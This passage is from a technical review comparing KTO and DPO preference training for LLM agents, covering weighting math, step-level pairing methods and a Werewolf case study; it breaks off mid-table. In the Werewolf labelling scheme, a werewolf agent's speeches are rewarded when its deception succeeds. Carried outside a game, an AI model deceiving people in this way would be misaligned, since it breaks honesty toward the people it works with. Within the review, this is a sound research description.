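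| Log-ratio of the bad action | Weight in KTO | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.0043 | 0.0039 |
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 |
| +10 | 0.0201 | 0.0690 |
| +30 | 0.0047 | 0.0943 |

Once training has made the bad action very unlikely, both methods do little to change its probability further. When training has made it much more likely, KTO gives it a much smaller weight than DPO does. At +30, u is 2.95 and the weight in KTO is 0.1 × 0.950 × 0.050 = 0.0047, about a twentieth of DPO's.

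This low weight helps when the label is wrong. Suppose the action is correct, and many similar examples have taught the model to take it, but a careless annotator marked this one as bad. KTO gives the mistaken label little weight, whereas DPO gives it almost full weight. But if the label is right and the model has picked up a bad habit by generalising from other examples, KTO barely corrects the habit. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore underfit, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. At β = 0.01 the same action would keep 98% of the maximum weight, compared with 19% at β = 0.1.

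Two details limit how much this matters for agents. Even an error that the reference policy made constantly starts with a log-ratio of zero, where KTO's weight is highest. An action's log-ratio also has an upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1. For a click that the reference policy chose 10% of the time, that limit is 2.3. However likely a bad click of this kind becomes, it keeps nearly the full weight, so KTO doesn't ignore the error, but it also doesn't protect the agent if the label is wrong. The log-ratio can still fall very low, and KTO would be slow to restore a correct click that training had almost eliminated.

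Another reason frequent bad actions are hard to correct is that the weight multiplies ∇ log π(a | s), which is close to zero when the action's probability is close to 1. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and takes the bad one 99% of the time. With equal weights, an update on the bad action shifts the scores that the model turns into probabilities only about a hundredth as far as an update on the good action would. A DPO pair always includes the good action, but KTO can learn from it only if someone has recorded and labelled it in the same state or a very similar one.

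KTO's smaller weights, which are half of DPO's at the start of training, also affect the choice of learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times that of DPO, and they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. But Hugging Face advises staying at or below 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1.

### What the paper proves

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected binary labels to be a weaker signal than comparisons, but thought more data might make up for this. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO even on the same data. One theoretical reason they offer is the shrinking weight, which they say protects against noisy labels.

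KTO and DPO also differ when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% prefer response A to response B and 40% prefer B. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. If the reference policy wrote B more than 58 times as often as A, DPO's optimal policy would still write B more often, even though most annotators prefer A. KTO's optimal policy always writes A if λ_D and λ_U are equal.

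The proof assumes that z0 is fixed and that training runs until the loss can fall no further. It also treats DPO's tendency to stay close to the reference policy when the evidence for a change is weak as a fault, but DPO is designed to do this, and one could defend it. KTO's optimal policy would produce A every time even if only 51% of annotators preferred it. In theory, an agent trained with KTO that had two nearly equal ways of doing a task would abandon one of them completely. In practice, how far this goes depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

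The third argument is that a policy can fit people's preferences without giving them the most value. Rafailov and colleagues had shown that adding the same amount to every reward in a state changes neither the preferences there nor the optimal policy. But Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it changes the values a logistic value function assigns. They use this to explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with a language-model judge.

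The proof adds h to the action's reward but keeps the reference point fixed. If the reference point were the average reward in the same state, it would also rise by h, and the values would not change. The result therefore depends on a reference point that does not adjust to the state. It also doesn't show that KTO chooses better actions, because adding h doesn't change which action is best in each state.

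### One reference point for many states

The partition function Z(s) cancels in DPO because both actions in a pair come from the same state. KTO scores actions without pairs, and subtracting a shared z0 does not remove Z(s). In the earlier example with β = 1, a good action has a reward of 1 in both states, but its optimal log-ratio is 0.065 in the easy state and 0.841 in the hard one. Subtracting the same z0 from both leaves the gap of 0.776. Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming that Z is the same for every prompt in a batch.

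A separate, exact z0 for each state would solve the problem. Under the optimal policy, β times the KL divergence in a state equals the policy's average reward there minus β log Z(s). Subtracting this from the equation for a single action gives

β × [ ρ(s, a) − KL(s) ] = r(s, a) − average reward in s

Z(s) cancels without a pair of actions to compare. The remaining value measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice in that state. It is 0.039 in the easy state, where the policy nearly always acts well, and 0.768 in the hard one.

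The error from sharing z0 is β times the difference between a state's own KL divergence and the shared value. In this example the divergences are 0.026 and 0.073, so using their average puts each state off by only 0.024. The error can be much larger if the divergence varies a lot between states. Suppose β is 0.1, and the divergence is 2 in states where the agent only clicks and 40 in states where it first writes a page of reasoning. A shared value of 21 then puts both off by 1.9, and an action at its own state's reference point gets less than half the weight it should.

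A wrong reference point changes only the size of an update, but labels can do more damage because they determine whether KTO raises or lowers an action's probability. Suppose a developer labels every action with the outcome of its run and weights the two classes equally. In a hard state, even the best action might lead to success only 30% of the time, so most of its labels are bad and KTO lowers its probability. In an easy state, KTO raises the probability of a careless action that leads to success 80% of the time. If the worse actions in the hard state appear in the data equally often, KTO lowers their probabilities more, but some of the lost probability may go to actions absent from the data. Labels that record whether each action raised the chance of success, as in *CUARewardBench*, avoid this problem because they take the state into account.

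### Attempts to account for the state

Several groups have tried to replace the shared reference point with one that depends on the state. Richemond and colleagues train a second network to estimate each prompt's value, and their loss pulls β times the log-ratio towards the reward minus that value. In the example, this loss would pull the log-ratio towards its optimum in each state.

They also tested a version with one value for the whole batch. A language model preferred its responses to the SFT model's 72.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the version with separate values. Their full method also beat KTO in direct comparisons, winning 63.4% with a smaller model and 57.5% with a larger one. This test is less informative about the reference point, because their method learned from numerical scores while KTO learned only whether each score was above the batch average.

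In *PIPA*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) reinterpret z0 as an assumption about how common good actions are. They show that KTO with β = 1 is equivalent to fitting a model in which z0 is the log odds that an output in a given state is bad. If 90% of actions in a state are good, z0 should be log(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.2, and if 10% are good, it should be +2.2. KTO cannot represent a state where most actions are good, because its z0 is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

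Their own method learns this proportion from the data, for each prompt and each point within a solution. When they fixed it at 50% everywhere, which corresponds to z0 = 0, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 73.5% on school mathematics problems and from 51.8% to 47.9% on harder competition problems. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a state-specific term can help, at least in mathematics. We can't infer how much accuracy KTO itself loses without such a term, because their method also uses a different loss function.

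In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) study the mix of labels across states. They train the policy to classify each response as good or bad, with β times the log-ratio as the score. They prove that for any pair, the sum of the two classification losses is greater than the DPO loss, so a small sum guarantees a small DPO loss. The proof works only if the good and bad responses come from the same mix of prompts. A deployed model that writes well but codes badly would break this condition, since most of its good labels would come from writing prompts and most of its bad ones from coding prompts.

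In a test of this, good responses came mainly from one kind of task and bad responses mainly from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both good and bad responses, the KTO-trained model did worse than the SFT model on the task that supplied most of the bad responses. Agent data could easily have the same imbalance, with good labels coming from easy states and bad labels from hard ones.

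Jung and colleagues correct the mix of good and bad responses by training a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether a response is likely to be good. They then multiply the weight of each bad response by the predicted odds. Suppose a developer has 100 actions from an easy state, 90 of them good, and 100 from a hard state, 10 of them good. The 10 bad actions in the easy state each get a weight of 9, and the 90 in the hard state each get 1/9. Good and bad actions now have equal total weight within each state, but the easy state has nine times the total weight of the hard one, where the agent has more to learn.

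Reweighting the good responses by the inverse odds would balance each state too, and would emphasize the hard one. Jung and colleagues also tried this, and it gave the best result on one of three datasets but did worse than no reweighting on another.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) changes the reward to avoid estimating Z(s). It scores each response by its rank among the responses that the reference policy would give to the same prompt. These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z has the same known value in every state, and the method can learn from one response at a time. But to rank an agent's action, the developer needs to know how good the reference policy's other actions in that state would be, which usually means returning to the state and trying them.

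## How much of an agent's experience can each method use?

KTO can learn from any action labeled good or bad, whereas DPO also needs a second action from the same state, which an agent's ordinary attempts rarely provide. This is the main practical argument for using KTO on agents, but it addresses only the missing second action. The data can also lack the labels that KTO needs.

*Data coverage* is the share of collected steps that yield a training signal. *Response coverage* describes whether the data contain good actions for the states that matter. If an agent fails at the same login page a hundred times, KTO can use all hundred labelled actions, so data coverage is complete. But if the agent never pressed the right button, none of those labels identifies it.

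### The arithmetic of matched pairs

Let p be the probability that the agent acts well in some state, and let the developer sample k actions there. A matched pair needs at least one good action and one bad one. The samples are all good with probability pᵏ and all bad with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of a matched pair = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 4, the probability of getting a pair in a given state is 1 − 0.6561 − 0.0001, or about 0.34. Sampling four actions in each of ten such states therefore takes forty samples and yields a pair in about 3.4 states on average. KTO can use ten labels from ten actions, one in each state.

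| Samples in the state | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The top row describes a log of ordinary attempts in which every state occurs once. The formula gives the same result for p = 0.1 as for p = 0.9, so pairs are scarce both when the agent is usually right and when it is usually wrong. To have a 95% chance of getting a pair, the developer needs 29 samples at p = 0.9 and 299 at p = 0.99.

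These numbers make KTO look much more efficient than it is, because they measure how many examples each method uses, not how much the policy learns from each one. Suppose training has just begun and each state allows only two actions, a good one that the agent takes 90% of the time and a bad one. An update on one action shifts the model's scores in proportion to 1 minus that action's probability, so the shift is 0.1 for the good action and 0.9 for the bad one. The forty samples contain about 36 good actions and 4 bad ones, for a total of 36 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 7.2. KTO multiplies this by its starting weight, which is β/4 when good and bad labels count equally, to give 1.8β. A DPO pair combines both shifts, 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and has a starting weight of β/2, so 3.4 pairs give 1.7β.

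The two methods move the policy about equally far with the same forty samples, although DPO can use only a third of the states. DPO mostly leaves out correct actions in states where the agent made no mistake, and these teach the policy little. KTO's advantage in this example is that the developer never has to return to a state. Ten labels from ten ordinary steps give KTO 0.45β, a quarter of the total for a quarter of the samples, while DPO gets nothing from the same steps.

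A label may also carry less information than a comparison, as Ethayarajh and colleagues expected. In a state where 90% of actions are good, a label carries 0.47 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a comparison that is equally likely to go either way. Two good actions also get the same label even if one saves the agent ten steps, while someone comparing them could prefer the quicker one. DPO doesn't gain this extra information if the developer builds its pairs from labels, because a pair of one good and one bad action contains no more information than the two labels did.

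KTO can't use every step as marked either, because it has no class for neutral steps, such as those marked 0 in the scheme of Fan and colleagues. The developer has to drop these steps or force them into one of KTO's two classes.

### Good actions that the agent never tries

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if a good response to a prompt never appears in the comparisons, a DPO update leaves its probability unchanged. This is because DPO's loss has no term for responses that nobody compared.

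The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio separately. In a real model, all responses share the same parameters, so training on some changes the others, and the theorem is too strong if read literally. It still shows that DPO cannot directly promote a good action that is missing from the data. The agent can learn such an action only as a side effect of training on other actions.

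KTO has this problem too, even though it uses single labels. Its loss also contains log-ratios only for recorded actions, apart from those in the reference point, which has no gradient. If the agent takes the right action 2% of the time, there is a 92% chance that four samples won't include it and a 45% chance that forty won't, even if every sample is labelled.

KTO can still learn from a state where every sampled action was bad. DPO gets no good-and-bad pair there, whereas KTO makes the sampled actions less likely. Most of the probability they lose goes to other actions that were already likely. Suppose a state has two bad actions, with probabilities of 70% and 28%, and a good one at 2%. If training adjusts the three actions' scores directly, a bad label on the first action raises the log-probability of the second nearly three times as fast as that of the good one. Further bad labels can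 lead the agent to the right action by elimination when it is choosing among three buttons, but not when the action is a paragraph of text.

Pan and colleagues measured how much the quality of the chosen and rejected responses in a pair matters. They sorted chat responses into five tiers with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. On one dataset, when the rejected response always came from the worst tier, improving the chosen response from the "low" tier to the best raised the win rate on a standard chat test from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response always came from the best tier, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whatever the quality of the rejected one. Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap within the pair, but widening the gap while keeping the chosen response the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

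These results come from single-turn chat, and on school mathematics problems the choice of tiers changed results by about two points at most. If they carry over to agents, a developer should put more effort into finding a good action for each important state than into finding an instructive mistake.

### Making the second action

The simplest way to get a second action is to run the model again on the same recorded state. In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for an agent that operates phones and reasons in several stages before it acts. They sample several passages of reasoning for each screen in an existing dataset, where annotators had already marked the correct action. The chosen passage must lead to the marked action, and every stage of its reasoning must make that action easier to predict. The rejected passage leads to some other action.

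The method doesn't carry out the sampled actions, so it can run without a working phone. It needs a marked action for every screen and treats any other action as wrong, even one that would have worked. It also yields no pair when the samples are all right or all wrong, as in the arithmetic above. The finished agent matched the marked action on 67.0% of steps in one dataset, versus 65.4% for the best earlier agent in the comparison. Since the agent also had a new architecture and several rounds of SFT, we can't tell how much the pairs contributed.

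#### Correcting the first error

A developer can avoid most of the sampling by returning only to states where the agent is known to have gone wrong. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to mathematics in *Step-DPO*. They collected wrong solutions, and a person or GPT-4 found the first incorrect step in each. The model then wrote several new continuations from the last correct step. Lai and colleagues kept the continuations that reached the right answer and paired the first step from one of them with the original mistake.

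In the example with ten recorded steps, about one step is bad. A new sample in that state is good 90% of the time, so the developer needs 1.1 extra samples on average to complete the pair. Collecting four samples in each of the ten states, including the recorded one, would take thirty extra samples. By the same calculation as before, this one pair moves the policy by 0.5β, slightly more than KTO's ten labels do. DPO's low data coverage is therefore a very small disadvantage for a developer who can find the error and return to it.

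With about 10,000 such pairs, Lai and colleagues raised accuracy on a set of competition problems by 1.0 to 3.0 points, with mostly larger gains for larger models. These gains are relative to each model before the training, so they don't measure the method's advantage over DPO on whole solutions, though the paper reports that ordinary DPO helped only marginally. Lai and colleagues found that corrections sampled from the model itself worked better than corrections written by people or GPT-4. They explain that the model gives text from other sources such a low probability that training can't easily raise it.

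Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that this approach ignores every step except the first wrong one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They instead train a reward model to score every step of a solution and use those scores in the loss. For agents, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, a method that intervenes on steps of a failed attempt to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a validated correction.

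#### Returning to a state

In mathematics the state is only text, so returning to a step means deleting what came after it. In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this to look for the most important step of a solution. They continue the solution several times from each step to estimate the chance of a right answer before and after it, and pick the step that raises this chance the most. From there they generate a pair of continuations, one successful and one unsuccessful. They report that the method improved five training algorithms across seven sets of reasoning problems, and that returning to a random step worked less well.

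Finding the right step takes a lot of computation. With ten steps and five continuations from each, the search generates fifty partial solutions to produce the first pair. Each pair also includes everything written after the chosen step, so DPO still credits or blames later steps that may not deserve it.

Restoring an agent that works with files or websites requires restoring its environment as well as its text. Shen and colleagues managed this for most of their coding attempts, but it is harder when the environment includes other people.

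#### Tree search

Tree search produces pairs in many states at once. *Agent Q* (2024) trains web agents with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of attempts and explores promising branches more often. On each page, the model proposes several actions, and a critic, a copy of the same base model, ranks them. The agent follows one branch to the end of the task, and the search adds the outcome to a running average for every action along the way. Each action's estimated value combines this average with the critic's ranking, and two actions on the same page become a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold.

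The method's largest test was on OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site, where GPT-4V judged whether each booking had succeeded.

| Training | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| SFT on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| Or DPO on pairs from tree search, outcomes only | 75.2% |
| Or DPO on pairs from tree search, with the critic | 81.7% |

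Comparing single actions therefore scored 3.4 points higher than comparing whole attempts, and the critic added another 6.5. Finer credit may not explain all of the 3.4 points, because tree search also tries actions that the agent would seldom take in an ordinary attempt, which may have improved response coverage.

On WebShop, the simulated shop, the full method beat DPO trained on whole attempts by only 0.9 points. *Agent Q* attributes the small gap to WebShop's shorter tasks, which average 6.8 steps, compared with 13.9 on OpenTable. This fits the earlier point that feedback on single steps should matter most in long tasks, but the two tests also used different models.

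An agent that compares two actions by searching in a live environment has to carry out both, including the bad one. *Agent Q* warns that mistakes with emails, payments or official filings may be hard to reverse, which limits the sites where such an agent can safely explore. Labelling recorded actions doesn't carry this risk.

#### An expert's step against the agent's

Demonstrations can supply good actions that the agent would not find on its own. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) describes a method that first trains an agent to imitate expert attempts. The method then compares the expert's step with the agent's own step in the same state. To estimate the value of a step, it lets an agent finish the task from that step several times and averages the results.

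If the expert always acts well, one sample from the agent produces a pair with probability 1 − p, the chance that the agent's action is wrong. This probability is 0.1 where the agent is right 90% of the time and 0.9 where it is right 10% of the time. The method works even if the agent would never take the right action, so demonstrations improve response coverage, which more labels on the agent's own actions can't do. KTO could benefit too, because a developer can label the expert's steps as good and train on them unpaired.

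It is less clear how much the comparison adds to the demonstration. Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO with a small β is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drift. Pushing down samples from the policy's whole range of outputs moves the policy in no consistent direction, so the rejected responses contribute almost nothing on average. In chat experiments, DPO of this kind scored 37.6% to SFT's 35.8% on one dataset, and 19.0% to 18.7% on another. The argument is weaker if the developer keeps only the cases where the agent's action was worse, since the rejected actions are then no longer typical of the policy.

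#### Human choices between candidates

People can also compare candidate actions while the agent is working. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (July 2026), Gao, Sheng and colleagues published 57,239 pairs collected this way. Their agents live in a simulated town and have to organise or attend events, such as a coffee tasting, while each knows only part of the plan. At every decision, GPT-4o proposed three outputs, and one of eight annotators chose the best or wrote a better one. The decisions included actions, remarks to other agents, and internal steps such as rating a memory's importance.

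Each choice produces two pairs, or three if the annotator wrote a new answer, so the dataset covers about 28,000 decisions. DPO can use every one of them, but only because the system generated three candidates each time and a person judged them. Annotators wrote their own answer in about 4% of all decisions and about 12% of decisions about what to say. These shares roughly indicate how often all three candidates fell short, although an annotator in a hurry might have settled for a mediocre one.

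Gao and colleagues trained three open models with SFT on the accepted outputs and then with DPO on the pairs. They tested the models on ten new events, and two language models rated the agents' behaviour from 1 to 5. The table gives the average changes across the three models.

| Quality rated | Gain from SFT | Further change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right place | +0.50 | +0.21 |
| Acting at the right time | +0.70 | −0.04 |
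| Fulfilling the assigned role | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| Respecting the event's constraints | +0.74 | +0.01 |
| Quality of interaction | +0.52 | +0.08 |

On average, DPO added about a tenth as much improvement as SFT. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that the better output in each pair matters most. Some of the gain from SFT probably doesn't come from human judgment, because most accepted outputs came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the three being trained. Separating the two effects would require training the same models on randomly chosen GPT-4o outputs.

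### Online methods and repeated states

Online reinforcement learning generates new attempts throughout training, but it has the same shortage of comparable actions. Feng and colleagues' Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) looks for situations that recur across several attempts at one task. It groups the actions taken in each situation and gives each action a score based on its attempt's final reward, discounted for each step between the action and the reward. An action's step-level credit is its score minus the group's average, optionally divided by the group's spread.

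This credit is zero if an action is the only one taken in its situation, or if all the actions taken there led to equal scores. GiGPO therefore also gives every action a credit for the whole attempt. With both credits, it beat a method that uses only whole-attempt credit by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld and more than 9 on WebShop.

Feng and colleagues found that over 65% of the distinct situations in ALFWorld recurred. For the same game, He and colleagues found that 97% of steps took place in recurring situations. The two measures differ because a room that agents enter forty times is one situation but forty steps. Some of this repetition comes from poor play, as Feng and colleagues note that loops and useless actions bring agents back to the same page or room. A better agent would presumably repeat itself less and leave fewer actions to compare.

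These figures are the closest we have to a measurement of how many steps DPO could use, but they set only an upper limit. Visits to the same situation can form a pair only if their actions also differ in quality and their histories are similar enough. None of the studies here counts the pairs that meet these conditions or compares that number with the number of steps KTO could use, so KTO's advantage in data coverage has been argued but not yet measured.

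*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by building actual pairs from repeated situations. Its method, MCGPO, matches actions on both the situation and the progress so far, to avoid comparing actions from different stages of a task. It splits eight attempts at a task into two halves, takes pairs from one half, and uses the success rates of the same actions in the other half to decide which action in each pair is better. It gives less weight to pairs based on few attempts.

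MCGPO keeps at most two pairs from each half, or eight actions in total, while eight WebShop attempts can contain up to 120 steps. The pairs therefore supplement ordinary reinforcement learning on the full set of attempts. Adding them to a strong existing method raised success by 0.47 to 1.46 points for two older models on ALFWorld and WebShop, and by 3.96 and 5.16 points for two newer models on WebShop. The smallest gain is well within the variation between training runs. On WebShop, MCGPO also measures progress with the program that scores the task, and most real tasks don't have such a program.

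Matching is harder when the environment returns free text. *STAPO* (2026) groups structured observations only if they are identical, but groups free-text observations if they are similar. This finds more matches but risks treating two different situations as the same.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid matching altogether, because in open-ended conversation the same state seldom occurs twice. Their method, iStar, ranks whole attempts at one task. It trains a separate reward model on pairs of better and worse attempts, using the whole-attempt form of DPO's loss. Each action's reward is then β times its own log-ratio, measured against a recent copy of the agent:

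step reward = β × log [ π_reward(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ]

Under the derivation for whole attempts, this quantity estimates how much the action raised the expected final score, after allowing for drift. The reward model is trained without scores for single actions, so it must learn from many pairs which actions tend to appear in the better attempts. iStar subtracts the average over all steps in the group, regardless of state, and adds the result to the credit for the whole attempt.

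So every action gets a step-level reward without a label or a matching action. The method still needs attempts with different outcomes, so the formula for matched pairs also applies to whole tasks. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, there is a 57% chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure.

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that iStar got better results than GiGPO on WebShop. They also tested it in SOTOPIA, a simulation in which agents pursue private goals in conversation. Goal completion rose by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. DPO on whole attempts is biased when another speaker supplies the replies, but these gains suggest that step rewards learned this way can still be useful, at least when the agent also learns from the actual outcome.

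## Does per-action KTO win more games?

Games in which players talk to each other are a natural test for per-action KTO, because the same state almost never occurs twice and other players' replies bias DPO on whole attempts. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. Their method, MaKTO, made a language model modestly better at the game than imitation alone did. They did not train a model with DPO, so their results don't show which of the two methods wins more games.

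In their main version of Werewolf, nine players secretly receive roles. Three are werewolves, who know each other. The other six form the village: three ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Guard. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the Guard protects one player. The Witch can cure the night's victim once and poison a player once. By day the survivors speak in turn and then vote one player out. The village wins by removing all the werewolves, and the werewolves win by removing either all three ordinary villagers or the Seer, the Witch and the Guard.

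An agent's state includes its role, the record of deaths and votes, and what every player has said. Its actions are night moves, votes and speeches, and it writes some reasoning or an outline with each.

### From imitation to KTO

Ye and colleagues began with SFT. Seventeen experienced players annotated 331 games, writing down the reasons for their decisions. The games contain 3,759 speeches, 2,698 night actions and 3,875 votes. Ye and colleagues turned them into about 12,000 training examples and added several hundred explanations of jargon and strategy and 12,000 general examples. They then trained the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5.

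The annotated games include both good and poor decisions, and SFT trains the model to imitate both. The model then collected its own experience by playing many games with and against a varied pool of other models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and several fine-tuned open models. Ye and colleagues had found that models trained only by imitation or against themselves became rigid. For example, one such model played well when two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one did or when more than three did.

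They give two reasons for using KTO on this experience. Online reinforcement learning would be slow to converge, since players can say almost anything and the recorded games cover only a tiny part of what they could say. DPO would need pairs of actions, which are hard to get when each player acts only once in each situation. KTO needs only a label for whether a single action was acceptable, which the rules of the game and the other players' reactions often show.

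Pairs could be collected in this setting, so the argument against DPO is about the extra work they require. All the players in training are programs, so a developer could save a game, generate a second speech from the same state, and play both versions on to the vote. Pairing votes would take even less work. The software has each player's role, so a rule that marks a recorded vote as good or bad could also judge a vote that the agent never cast.

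### Labels for nights, votes and speeches

The labels for night moves and votes come from hand-written rules, while the labels for speeches come from the other players' votes and from GPT-4o, which checks whether the speeches agree with the known facts of the game. The table gives some of the criteria.

| Action | Source of the label | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night move | Rules | The Seer finds a werewolf; the Witch cures the first night's victim | The Witch poisons a villager; the Guard protects a werewolf |
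| Vote | Rules | A villager helps to vote out a werewolf | A villager helps to vote out another villager, abstains, or votes differently from the Seer |
| Speech | The vote that follows | A villager gets no votes; a werewolf survives | The players vote the speaker out |
| Speech | GPT-4o | The speech fits the facts | The speech contradicts the facts |

A werewolf's speech therefore gets a good label when its deception works. The rules also use roles hidden from the agent, so a vote that was sensible given the available evidence can still get a bad label.

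In one of the games that Ye and colleagues print in full, MaKTO played all six members of the village and three people played the werewolves. On the first night the werewolves attacked one of their own, player 7, and the Witch used the cure. The criteria would mark this action as good, although it saved a werewolf. Ye and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the Witch cannot detect such a trick and might lose a crucial player if she withheld the cure.

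The next day player 7 falsely claimed to be the Seer, and the players voted out the real one by six votes to three. The Witch, the Guard and an ordinary villager voted with the werewolves, so their three votes would be labeled bad under the rules. Two other villagers correctly voted for player 7, but their votes would get no good label because the rule for ordinary villagers requires the werewolf to leave the game. The real Seer's speech would be labeled bad because the vote went against it. It may also have deserved that label because it announced a result for player 9 when, according to the printed record, the Seer had checked player 8.

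The village recovered and won on the third day, so an outcome label would have marked all its actions as good, including the three votes that removed its own Seer.

The KTO training set had 20,000 labelled actions, 12,000 good and 8,000 bad. Ye and colleagues gave good actions a weight of 0.7 and bad ones a weight of 1.0, which makes the weighted totals 8,400 and 8,000. Their ratio, 1.05, is within the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. With these weights, KTO raises the probability of an action in a given state only if more than 59% of its labels in that state are good.

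### Win rates against other models

In the main tournament, one model controlled the whole village and another controlled all the werewolves. Each pair of models played 100 games, 50 on each side. The opponents included a mixed agent, in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning made the decisions and a language model wrote the speeches.

| Agent | Average win rate | MaKTO's win rate against it |
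|---|---|---|
| MaKTO, 72B | 0.610 | – |
| Mixed agent | 0.550 | 0.53 |
| SFT only, 14B | 0.547 | 0.51 |
| SFT only, 72B | 0.546 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.481 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.270 | 0.88 |

Each average includes a 0.50 for the agent's games against itself. Ye and colleagues report that MaKTO beat GPT-4o by 23.0%. This is a relative gain (0.610 / 0.496 = 1.230), equal to 11.4 percentage points. The reported 10.9% gain over the mixed agent is also relative, and equals 6.0 points.

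In a single 100-game match between roughly equal players, the win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. MaKTO's 58 wins against the 72B SFT model are compatible with a true win rate from 48% to 67%. Win rates of 0.51, 0.53 and 0.58 are therefore not significantly better than 0.5, although the paper describes every win rate above 0.5 that way. The averages are more reliable because they draw on several matches, and the lead over GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

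Only the comparison with the 72B SFT model measures what KTO added, since both models had the same imitation training. Against the five opponents they shared, MaKTO won 63.8% of its games and the SFT model won 58.0%. The difference of 5.8 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is borderline by itself. But MaKTO also won the direct match, and the two results together make a real improvement likely.

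Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the opponents. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were in both the training pool and the test, and MaKTO's biggest gain over the SFT model, 12 points, was against GPT-4o mini. Ye and colleagues also tested a version of the game, absent from the KTO data, that replaces the Guard with a Hunter, who can shoot another player when eliminated. MaKTO still averaged more than the 72B SFT model, 0.563 to 0.507, but its lead over GPT-4o disappeared. GPT-4o averaged 0.560 and won 54% of its games against MaKTO.

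GPT-4o is also an old model to test against. *Game Arena* (2026) rates newer models over 31,472 games of Werewolf and ranks Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview highest. We can't infer from the 2025 tournament how MaKTO would do against them.

MaKTO's play changed as the labels encouraged. In games against GPT-4o werewolves, the 72B SFT model's Witch cured the first night's victim 58% of the time, and MaKTO's did so every time. The share of games in which the Witch correctly poisoned a werewolf rose from 48% to 72%, and the Guard's rate of protecting werewolves fell from 9.5% to 2.3%. These measures largely repeat the labelling rules, so they show that the model learned the rules. Win rates are needed to tell whether the rules are good strategy.

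There is less evidence that KTO made the model better at identifying werewolves. On 51 recorded games between humans, MaKTO and the 72B SFT model both scored 0.734 on a measure that combines how many werewolves a model finds with how often it accuses the wrong player. MaKTO's votes were right 73.8% of the time and the SFT model's 71.1%, a small difference for 484 votes.

### Games against experts

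MaKTO also played 20 games against teams of experienced human players, each of whom had played at least 1,000 games. It won 12, five of ten as the village and seven of ten as the werewolves. With so few games, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 39% to 78%. A player only as strong as the experts would win at least 12 of 20 games about a quarter of the time. MaKTO may be as good as these experts, as Ye and colleagues conclude, but it could also be clearly weaker or stronger.

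In 30 further games with mixed teams of people and models, MaKTO won 61.8% of the time, with a reported error of 8.3 points. The human players averaged 54%, though three of them did better than MaKTO. A player's win rate in mixed teams also depends on their teammates.

Neither result isolates KTO's contribution. The 20-game match had no SFT model for comparison. Ye and colleagues did compare how human MaKTO and the SFT model seem, by asking the human players to judge whether each of the other participants was a person or a machine. The players correctly identified MaKTO as a machine 48.9% of the time, the SFT model 53.0% and GPT-4o 76.6%, so most of MaKTO's resemblance to a human player probably comes from imitation during SFT.

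### Changing the labels and the opponents

The experiments most relevant to per-action feedback used the 14B model. Ye and colleagues trained one version on outcome labels, treating actions from won games as good and actions from lost games as bad. Another version played only against copies of the SFT model, and a third learned from labelled actions in the annotated expert games without playing. The table shows each version's results against the three opponents they all faced.

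| KTO training of the 14B model | GPT-4o | Mixed agent | SFT, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels, varied opponents | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
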